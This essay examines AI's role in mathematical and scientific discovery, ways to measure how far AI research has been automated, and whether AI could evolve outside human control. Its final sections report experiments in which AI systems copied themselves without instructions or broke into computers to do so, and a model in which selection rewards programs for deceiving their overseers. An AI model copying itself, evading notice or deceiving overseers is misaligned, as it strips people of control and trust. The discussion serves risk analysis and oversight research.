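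James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR in September that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting, but mathematicians couldn't yet learn much from it.

Lei and Ren, of Fudan University in Shanghai, have begun the rewriting. They published *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) within weeks and the second part in November, simplifying some steps but claiming no original mathematics. Other mathematicians have moved on to a new question. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) studies flows that share some properties of OpenAI's when the outside force is analytic, a stricter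 condition than being smooth. NPR's headline was therefore fair in September but is becoming less so, largely because humans are doing the explaining.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not recognised the solution. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours*. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result, that a fluid can break down with no outside force. Their 79-page paper depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported, and nobody outside the team had confirmed that their code proves the right statement.

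The gap between proof and understanding is even wider for the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge announced on the same day that he had proved. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps that he admits he doesn't fully understand. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians reported a day later that several checking programs had accepted every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

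Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, so a bare confirmation is worth less than it would be for Navier–Stokes. Mathematicians wanted to know why it was true. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that part of the hypothesis's value was that a proof would almost certainly need a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two fields. Alpöge's proof may contain one or the other, but it is too long and too rough for anyone to tell yet. Proofs written by people can be difficult too, and mathematicians are still working through the 900-page draft of a rival proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

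### Hundreds of answers

On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) introduced 722 more manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Understanding AI puts the number of significant results at 706. Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Reading one manuscript a day would take a mathematician almost two years, so which results people use will depend largely on which manuscripts they choose to read.

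Solving many problems is weak evidence that AI can find good questions. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of open problems. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved one of the better-known ones, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch also runs models on Erdős's problems as part of FrontierMath. There is already evidence that a very good mathematician thought each of these problems worth solving. If a model invented and solved a problem, someone would still have to decide whether the problem mattered.

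But an answer can also create important questions. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast a computer can solve a certain problem. Many researchers had not looked for faster methods in related areas because the hypothesis seemed to rule such methods out. If the disproof holds up, they have a reason to look again. The company also announced a proof, in all dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a rotating needle needs. It claimed to have solved part of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven Millennium problems, but is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it.

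Credit is harder to assign outside mathematics. In September Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). A laboratory test can show that an enzyme works, but not who first suspected it existed. Investigators would need the dated conversations with Claude and the group's notes to establish that.

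### Could AI have discovered general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a test of whether AI can produce a theory. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. David Benrimoh and colleagues (2026) describe a fuller version in Communications of the ACM. They would give an AI the data available before a known breakthrough and test whether it could independently produce the same insight or a formally equivalent one. They treat this ability as a mark of superintelligence, not just human-level AI.

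The cut-off date matters a great deal, because Einstein had the central idea of general relativity in 1907, when he realised that a person falling freely would not feel their own weight. He published it that year, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the sun's gravity would bend starlight, although he got only half the right amount. A model trained on everything up to 1911 would have this idea in its training data. It would still have to work out that gravity is a curvature of space and time and find the equations, which took Einstein four more years. A cut-off at the end of 1906 would test whether the model could come up with the idea itself.

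Michael Hla tried an early version of such a test. He trained a small language model only on text from before 1900, then gave it the results of landmark experiments. At times it suggested that light comes in definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Hla thought the model was too small to reason properly. Its successes are also hard to interpret, partly because Newton had argued that light consists of particles, so part of the first idea was already in old books. Hla also told the model which experiments to explain, whereas physicists in 1900 had thousands of results to consider and didn't know which few would overturn their theories.

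A prompt can give away even more. If it describes a man in a falling lift and asks what he feels, most of Einstein's work is already done. A stricter test would give the model the physics journals of Einstein's time and ask which problem was most worth working on. The researchers would fix the wording in advance and report every answer, because a model that proposes 10,000 theories might produce one that looks like relativity to someone who already knows relativity.

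Later knowledge can also leak into the training text. A library may date a physics book to 1890 when its copy is a reprint with a preface from 1950. A modern language model used to correct scanning errors or write practice questions may also introduce later knowledge. Researchers could check for leaks by asking the trained model about later events that nobody could have predicted, such as who became president. Correct answers would reveal a leak, but the test could miss a stray page about relativity.

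A failure to discover relativity would be ambiguous too. Far less text survives from before 1911 than current models train on, so a model might fail because it had too little training data to reason well. Researchers could check this by testing it on ordinary physics problems of the period. If it couldn't solve those, its failure would be weak evidence about whether AI can form theories.

Even a good physicist might fail this test. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory of gravity that was simpler than Einstein's and consistent with special relativity. It implied that gravity doesn't bend light, and astronomers found in 1919 that it does. A model that proposed Nordström's theory from the evidence of 1911 would have done excellent work and still failed the test. Examiners could avoid this by judging theories on the evidence available at the time, but they would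 then have to decide how highly to rate a theory that was later proved wrong.

As far as anyone knows, no one but Einstein would have passed the test. Thousands of physicists had access to the same journals and didn't produce general relativity. The mathematician David Hilbert reached closely related equations at almost the same time, in November 1915, but he had heard Einstein lecture on the subject that summer. Apparently someone else could find the answer once Einstein had explained the question. So failing the test wouldn't show that a model was worse than people in general, or even than most physics professors.

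Testing an AI model on one famous case is also not enough. The years from 1911 to 1915 brought Niels Bohr's model of the atom, Alfred Wegener's case for continental drift and the discovery of cosmic rays. Researchers could test the same AI model on dozens of such advances, large and small, along with some ideas that looked promising but turned out to be wrong. They could then compare how often the AI model picked the ideas that lasted with how often scientists did at the time.

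Simulated worlds avoid the problem of history because a model can't have read about newly invented laws. The British research agency ARIA has taken this approach, using worlds whose laws are hidden from the AI. People can explore the same worlds with the same number of experiments, which provides the human comparison that the relativity test lacks.

Such a world tests different abilities depending on what its designers hide. Suppose they change the law of gravity so that the force falls with the distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2. The model can measure the force at several distances and fit a curve, which takes skill but no new concept. In a harder world, objects might also have a property, like electric charge, that the model can't measure directly. The model would have to invent the concept of that property to make sense of its results. But the designers have still guaranteed that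 there is a law to find and that it can be written as a computer program. Scientists studying nature have no such guarantee, and may spend years on a pattern that turns out to be noise.

### Inventing a game like Go

Hassabis has also asked whether an AI could invent a game as good as Go, rather than an original move like AlphaGo's move 37. This would require a different kind of invention, because there is no hidden answer to match. A good game has rules that people can learn in minutes and strategies they can study for a lifetime.

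A much simpler program has already invented a good game. Around 2007 Cameron Browne, a games researcher, wrote a program called Ludi that combined rules from existing board games, played the resulting games against itself, and estimated which ones people would enjoy. One of its games, Yavalath, went on sale. Players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal board. Four in a row wins but three in a row loses, so a player can win by threatening to make four in a row where the opponent can only block by making three.

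Browne supplied the stock of rules and based Ludi's estimates of a game's appeal on games that people had ranked. Ludi could therefore find an appealing new combination of rules but could not introduce a different standard for what makes a game appealing. Nobody plays Yavalath as seriously as Go, which people have played for more than 2,000 years. Testers could quickly see whether an AI's new game was easy to learn and whether strong players kept finding better strategies, but they would have to wait much longer to see whether people kept playing it.

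### Can language models jump?

In 1952 Einstein drew a diagram of scientific thinking for his friend Maurice Solovine. He put experience at the bottom and the axioms of a theory at the top. Scientists deduce predictions from the axioms and compare them with experience. But they can't deduce the axioms from experience, so they have to jump. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models can generalise from examples and draw conclusions but can't make this jump.

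The results from mathematics don't directly refute him. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes were given the axioms, the equations and the exact statement to prove. They worked on the downward part of Einstein's diagram, where Lean can check every step. Physicists have no comparable program for checking whether an axiom is true of the world.

But these results make the downward part look less mechanical than the diagram suggests. Nothing in the equations leads directly to the idea of adding oscillating pulses to a collapsing vortex. Someone had to imagine the construction before anyone could verify it, much as Einstein had to imagine the falling man before he could calculate anything. The agents probably made a jump, if that means any useful idea that doesn't follow from the rules by routine steps. They didn't produce a new axiom or concept about nature, which a stricter definition would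 require, but they weren't asked to.

Massive trial and error might also replace the jump. A model can propose thousands of bad ideas if a checker can discard them easily. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, described a similar search when he defended Alpöge's proof, saying that Alpöge had found the right book in a library that holds every possible book. This kind of search works in mathematics because Lean can check whether a proof is valid. In physics, several theories may fit all the existing evidence, and a test between them may take years. The eclipse that supported Einstein's theory over Nordström's came four years after Einstein finished his.

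Zahavy's argument would be harder to defend if an AI introduced a concept to solve one problem and people then found it useful for others. The pulses may be an example. They were made for one vortex, but mathematicians study many other equations that might break down, and if the same mechanism works for those, OpenAI's agents will have contributed a method as well as an answer.

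## How could we measure whether research has passed from people to AI?

Investigators can divide the credit for a single proof between people and AI if they have enough of the messages and drafts from the work. But a field produces thousands of results, most without such records. To find out whether a field's research has passed to AI, investigators could measure how much of the work AI does, measure how much faster the field now advances, or estimate what would happen to the field without the people or without the AI. Most of the data so far concern AI companies' research on AI itself, which is also where Good expected his intelligence explosion to begin.

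### How much of the work does AI do?

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works alone. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels:

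- **AL3 (collaborates):** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4 (leads):** AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5 (fully autonomous):** AI identifies a problem, decides what work it requires, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so collaboration (AL3) accounted for at least 64%. None of the work reached AL5. Even at AL4, where Claude leads, a person chooses the goal by writing the prompt, so this work is delegated innovation at most.

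Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A model might give too much credit to work that resembles its own. Even a fair rater could misread the records, because a single remark from a researcher can redirect a project but takes up far less space than the agent's work. Anthropic could check for both problems by having researchers rate a random sample of their own projects without seeing the model's ratings.

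OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the working time of agents and people. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, so agents supplied about 76% of the hours. But high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Agent hours are also hard to compare with human hours, since ten agents might each spend an hour trying the same repair.

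OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, they also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

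A count of human interventions doesn't show how much each one mattered. One researcher might correct a file name, while another explains that the whole approach is wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that could set its own research questions with less human supervision. For such a system, interventions about what to study would matter far more than those about file names, so it would help to count them separately.

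All these figures come from the companies, which have commercial reasons to look advanced. One of OpenAI's indicators is harder to exaggerate because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the company's main support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. Agents have apparently replaced some of the help colleagues used to give, though this shows only that the agents are good at troubleshooting.

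### Why a large share may bring a small speed-up

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI reduces the time needed for 80 of them to zero. The other 20 days remain, so the project finishes five times sooner. If AI eliminates only 26 days, 74 remain and the speed-up is 100/74, or about 1.35. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Here s is the share of time that AI affects, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI did the 80 days' work ten times faster instead of instantly, the whole project would go only about 3.6 times faster.

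Anthropic says it met this problem when Claude began writing more code and human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap in software development. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Downloads are a better measure of innovation because they show whether anyone wanted the new software.

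Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research work, but that means it can speed up the research by at most 1.35 times only if the 26% is a share of time. Suppose AI leads 26 of a laboratory's 100 projects. If those 26 take a day each and the others take ten days, AI leads about 3% of the working time, and eliminating that time would barely speed up the research. If AI's projects take ten days each and the others take one, AI leads about 78% of the time, and the limit is 4.5 times. The saving would be smaller because projects that AI leads still take up a supervisor's time, though AI also saves time on projects where it only collaborates.

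Amdahl's law also assumes that researchers keep doing the same project in the same way. If designing molecules takes almost no time, the drug laboratory can design a million instead of a hundred and send only the most promising one to trial. The trial takes as long as before, but the drug may be better. The fivefold limit therefore applies to how much faster a given project finishes, and the value of the research could rise by more than that.

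### How ideas lead to more ideas

Measuring the pace of a field avoids the problem of deciding who did what. Economists often describe that pace with an idea production function, in a form that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ A^φ L^λ

The terms have the following meanings:

- **A** is the stock of ideas found so far, and **dA/dt** is the rate at which new ones arrive.
- **L** is the amount of research labour.
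- **δ** is a constant that sets how productive research is in general.
- **φ** describes how old ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they help, as a better microscope does, and negative if the easy discoveries have gone.
- **λ** describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling them raises the rate by only 41%.

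A field grows at a steady percentage rate only if new ideas arrive in proportion to the existing stock, A. If φ is 0.5 and A quadruples, new ideas arrive twice as fast, but the percentage growth rate halves. With λ at 1, the field would need twice as many researchers to restore that rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily.

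AI research could differ from most fields in that better ideas could directly produce more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues take A to be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. If AI did all the research, more efficient algorithms would let the same computers do more of it. In the simplest case, L rises in proportion to A, so the rate of new ideas depends on A^(φ+λ). Growth then accelerates if φ + λ is greater than 1 and slows if it is less. If φ is 0.5, a λ of 0.6 would produce Good's explosion, but with a λ of 0.4 growth would slow even though AI was doing all the research.

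Research needs computing power and data as well as labour. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its R&D computing power on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a thousand extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add computing power and data to the model. Some ideas also have a natural limit. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double that figure.

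They then estimated whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Multiplying the effort by some factor therefore seems to multiply efficiency by about the same factor in the long run.
2. When efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7, models gain about 6.5 ECI points.
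3. The acceleration sustains itself if those 6.5 points multiply research effort by more than 2.7. This requires each point to add about 15% to research effort.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI for engineers was still unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the researchers concluded that the feedback wasn't yet strong enough, though it was getting stronger.

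This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain numbers. They also cite an estimate that efficiency across all stages of training improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the engineers' 9%. But they think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, and engineers' labour is only one part of research effort, so the true gain per point may be well below 9%.

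Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not spread beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. A computer can check within hours whether a new algorithm trains a model more cheaply, while a drug company may have to wait years to learn whether a drug helps patients live longer. AI could therefore take over AI research well before it takes over medical research.

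### Has AI research sped up?

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a trial in which experienced software developers were randomly assigned to do some tasks with AI tools and others without. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to doubt surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing the small sample, the wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

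Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report from September 2026, found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, gives an outside view based on an 11-week investigation inside the company. The table compares METR's main result, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, with two self-reported figures, one from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

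| Measure at Anthropic | Change | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code shipped per engineer | 8 times as much as in 2021–2025 | Anthropic |
| Productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times that without AI | Staff, in informal polls and interviews |
| Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's version of the ECI |

Someone who saw only the first two rows could easily believe that Anthropic was making a decade of progress every year. The gap between the last two rows has at least two possible explanations. Staff may have overestimated their productivity, as the developers did in 2025, or they may have been right about their own tasks while other things, such as computing power, held the research back. In the idea production function, a twelvefold rise in labour would multiply the pace by only 1.9 if λ were about 0.26.

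The 1.9 figure has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and it depends on which models METR included. Several of the company's best models are unreleased, and thezvi points out that with only the public ones, one could argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from a single jump.

METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. If just over half of the extra 0.9 came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.45 times the earlier rate. So METR's result can be consistent with Anthropic's September finding that AI hadn't caused a sustained doubling. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought Anthropic had probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

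Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore can't check how METR reached its conclusion about the cause. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would soon stop the acceleration, but thezvi notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's assessment is still better evidence than a company's description of itself, because METR saw the material and could disclose that redactions had affected its findings.

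Pace alone also can't show whether AI is causing its own improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one for infectious diseases. It compares how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next with how quickly further progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, improvements build on each other from one generation of models to the next. This could begin before anyone noticed an acceleration, just as an epidemic can begin with a few cases. A company could progress very quickly with a number below 1 if it kept buying more computers and hiring more people.

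### Research without people, or without AI

A more direct approach is to imagine removing either the AI or the people who guide the research. Suppose three identical copies of the drug laboratory start work on the same day. The first keeps its chemists and its AI. The second switches off all its AI systems. In the third, the chemists and managers stop choosing diseases, giving advice and selecting results, although technicians still repair the robots. After ten years, outside experts compare what the three laboratories have produced.

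The table shows three possible outcomes, with the output of the first laboratory set at 100.

| People and AI | People only | AI only | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 5 | People do the research, with some help |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | People and AI depend on each other |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | Research has largely passed to AI |

In the second row, removing the people lowers output by 80 points, and so does removing the AI. These losses add up to 160 points, so the output can't be divided into a percentage for each side. A measure such as "AI does 26% of the work" requires such a division, so it can't reveal this overlap. Only the third laboratory tests autonomous innovation.

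No one could run the full test, because nobody has identical laboratories. An AI company would also be taking an enormous risk if it let its systems develop their successors unsupervised for ten years. But researchers can run smaller versions, and one group has already removed people from most of the work in two research projects.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model access, additional computing power for experiments, and the open web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as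 if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the authors gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

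The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the authors had started with, so a lack of ideas doesn't explain their failure. They tested these hypotheses on small or artificial data sets, dropped them when the results were poor, and settled for weaker claims. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

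Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on their research, while the agents had six days. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so they weren't specific to one model. Both models are now several months old. The most useful next step would be to repeat the test with current models and give a group of human researchers the same amount of time.

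A test could also remove people from a single decision, rather than from the whole project as Kirgis and colleagues did. The drug laboratory could run 100 projects in which agents do all the practical work. A chemist would choose the next experiment in 50 of them, picked at random, and an AI system would choose it in the rest. If the two groups did equally well, chemists would no longer add much at that stage. Anthropic has compared Claude's research decisions with people's. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from about half the time for Claude models from 2025. This figure is also self-reported, and it covers choices within research that people had already decided to do.

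Removing AI is easier, since a company could randomly assign some teams to the newest model and others to an older one, then count finished results after six months. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see such trials. They also suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental computing power to show how far one can replace the other. Since that is expensive, a company could start by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would have the usual weaknesses of a survey, but would show what they think limits progress.

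Teams that lose one system will look for a substitute. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one set of training workloads fell by 59.2% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures cover computing power for training and experiments, so they don't measure how much research Astra was doing. But they suggest that a removal test has to exclude close substitutes and measure research output, because total computer use may hardly change.

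The length of the test also matters. If a laboratory switched off its AI for one week, chemists could do their reading first and postpone designing molecules until the next week, so the loss would look small. Over several years, they couldn't postpone the work. They might also struggle because they had forgotten how to design molecules themselves, or because nobody had ever understood the software that AI wrote for them. The laboratory's output would then fall even if AI had never had an original idea. To separate these explanations, investigators would need a comparison group of chemists who had kept working without AI.

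## Could AI systems evolve without humans choosing what survives?

A company controls which AI systems run on its computers, so it can switch one off for an experiment. The company would lose that control if AI systems copied themselves and the versions that spread fastest displaced the rest. AI would then be subject to natural selection, as living things are.

### Three conditions

Natural selection requires copies with inherited differences that affect how many further copies are made. It doesn't require DNA or life, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out. Today's AI already meets these conditions in several ways.

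| What gets copied | Where differences come from | What determines which versions spread |
|---|---|---|
| A trained network | Further training, or training a smaller network to imitate it | Developers' tests and customers' choices |
| An agent's code | Edits by a person or a language model | A benchmark score or a programmer's judgement |
| Prompts and notes | Rewriting by users and agents | Whether people or other agents reuse them |
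| Text written by AI | Different answers from different models | What people publish, and what developers keep as training data |

Human choices matter in every row, but they aren't always deliberate selection. OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it to paying users within days because many of them missed its friendly manner. Nobody had planned to select models for that trait.

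*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers can't evolve into humans' successors until they can replicate without any human help and keep getting better at it. This may be too strict, since a flu virus evolves even though it needs a cell to copy it. AI systems could likewise evolve in ways nobody wanted even if people still copied them, as long as people no longer controlled which versions they copied.

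### Breeders and ecosystems

Szathmáry, who helped develop the theory of major transitions, thinks AI could bring about another one. He made the case with the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution*, published in the journal PNAS in 2026. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, according to the abstract quoted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*.

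The paper distinguishes two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the standard for success and control reproduction, as they do with AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment. For example, if a drug-design agent could copy itself onto any computer it could reach, versions that used less memory or escaped notice would spread, whether or not they were good at designing drugs.

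Evolvable AI could change much faster than living things. A mouse that learns to avoid a trap doesn't pass the lesson on in its genes, but an agent can copy everything it has learned into its successor. It can also design improvements to its successor instead of waiting for a beneficial mutation. Steels called the potential speed "deeply alarming" in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

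Evolving AI wouldn't need high intelligence to be dangerous, either. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports the paper's warning that evolving AI could conflict with human goals long before AGI, because it would compete with people for energy and computing power. *Robot Evolution* argues that evolving robots could do serious harm with only an animal's intelligence, especially if they cooperated as ants do.

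The three researchers want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under central human control that is "absolute and complete". Nobody has such control now, because anyone can download an open model, alter it and run as many copies as they can afford.

### Domesticated or feral?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts the distinction but disagrees about how close the second scenario is. He judges domestication by who controls reproduction. Breeders decide which dogs mate, and they seldom breed a dog that bites people. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, he explained that house cats are only partly domesticated because most roam and choose their own mates.

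In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies this test to current AI development. It involves repeated variation and selection, but people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage, so he calls it domesticated evolution. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) takes the danger seriously but considers it more distant than the PNAS paper does. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich had already agreed in *The Selfish Machine* that superintelligent AI could gravely endanger human societies if it reproduced and competed without human supervision.

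In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) made two separate arguments. The first is that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. Breeders of complex AI have to judge it by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Farmers have had a similar problem with barnyard grass, a weed in rice fields. They controlled which plants survived, but because they pulled up the ones that looked least like rice, the weed came to resemble rice over many generations.

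The second argument is that AI may soon escape from its breeders. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. These experiments show that unauthorised copying is possible, but not that the copies accumulated inherited differences or that some versions outcompeted others. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the copying wasn't yet a result of evolution. A large model also needs expensive processors, so an escaped population would have to keep finding computing power that nobody switched off.

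The reply appeals to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues go further and hold that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible. The Rio principle more clearly supports an inexpensive measure, such as a register of self-copying systems, than absolute control over all AI, which could be very expensive and greatly restrict freedom.

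Boudry is right about most AI development today, but his test would be easier to apply if someone specified how much control counts as domestication. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable thresholds and assessments of the whole system around a model. One possible measure is a reproduction number like the one proposed for AI research, but counting the new copies that each copy starts without human approval. At 0.8, 100 unauthorised copies would lead to 80, then 64, and the line would die out unless people or other systems added more. Above 1, the line would tend to grow until it ran out of computers or someone stopped it.

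### Programs that design their descendants

Selection can also be partly under human control. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) imagines programs that design their own descendants, while people decide how much computing power those descendants get. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power its descendants get.

The statistician Ronald Fisher showed in 1930 that without mutation, selection alone can't lower a population's average fitness. If half a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3, the average is 2. The fitter half leaves three times as many offspring, so it makes up three quarters of the next generation, and the average rises to 2.5.

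With redesign, the next generation depends on a second factor:

yₙ(t+1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Here yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, fₘ is its fitness, and Qₙₘ is the probability that program m's next design is program n. People set f, but Q depends on how the programs work. Biological mutations are mostly small and roughly reversible, whereas Harris arranges the programs in an infinite branching tree, where a single step can be a complete redesign and no lineage ever returns to an earlier program.

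Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because each program might design a slightly worse one. A program's own fitness also matters less than that of its descendants. Suppose program A has fitness 2 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and its descendants have fitness 1.5. After ten generations, A's line is twice its original size and B's is about 38 times its original size. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

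He found that fitness does approach its maximum under two further assumptions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only clones itself. Locked copies work like backups, so if a redesign fails, the earlier version still exists and can multiply.

Harris also considers what happens if people reward programs partly for deceiving them. Suppose capability can add up to 10 units to a program's fitness and deception up to 5. Only a program with the maximum score on both can reach 15, so selection increases both. This result requires the two rewards to add and the two traits to evolve independently. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for fooling people, but programs could still exploit faults in the tests.

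High average fitness might not be reassuring either, if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe. The model also leaves out communication between programs, competition that changes their strategies, and the combination of parts from different programs. The last omission matters because recombination has contributed much to biological and technological innovation.

### How fast could AI adapt?

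*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three kinds of evolution in a simple changing world. Its model works like a plant with two kinds of seed, one that grows only in wet years and one that grows only in dry years. If 60% of years are wet, a plant line does best in the long run when 60% of its seeds are the wet-year kind. A line with only one kind would die out in the first year that didn't suit it.

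A line with a different mix grows more slowly. The loss is:

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

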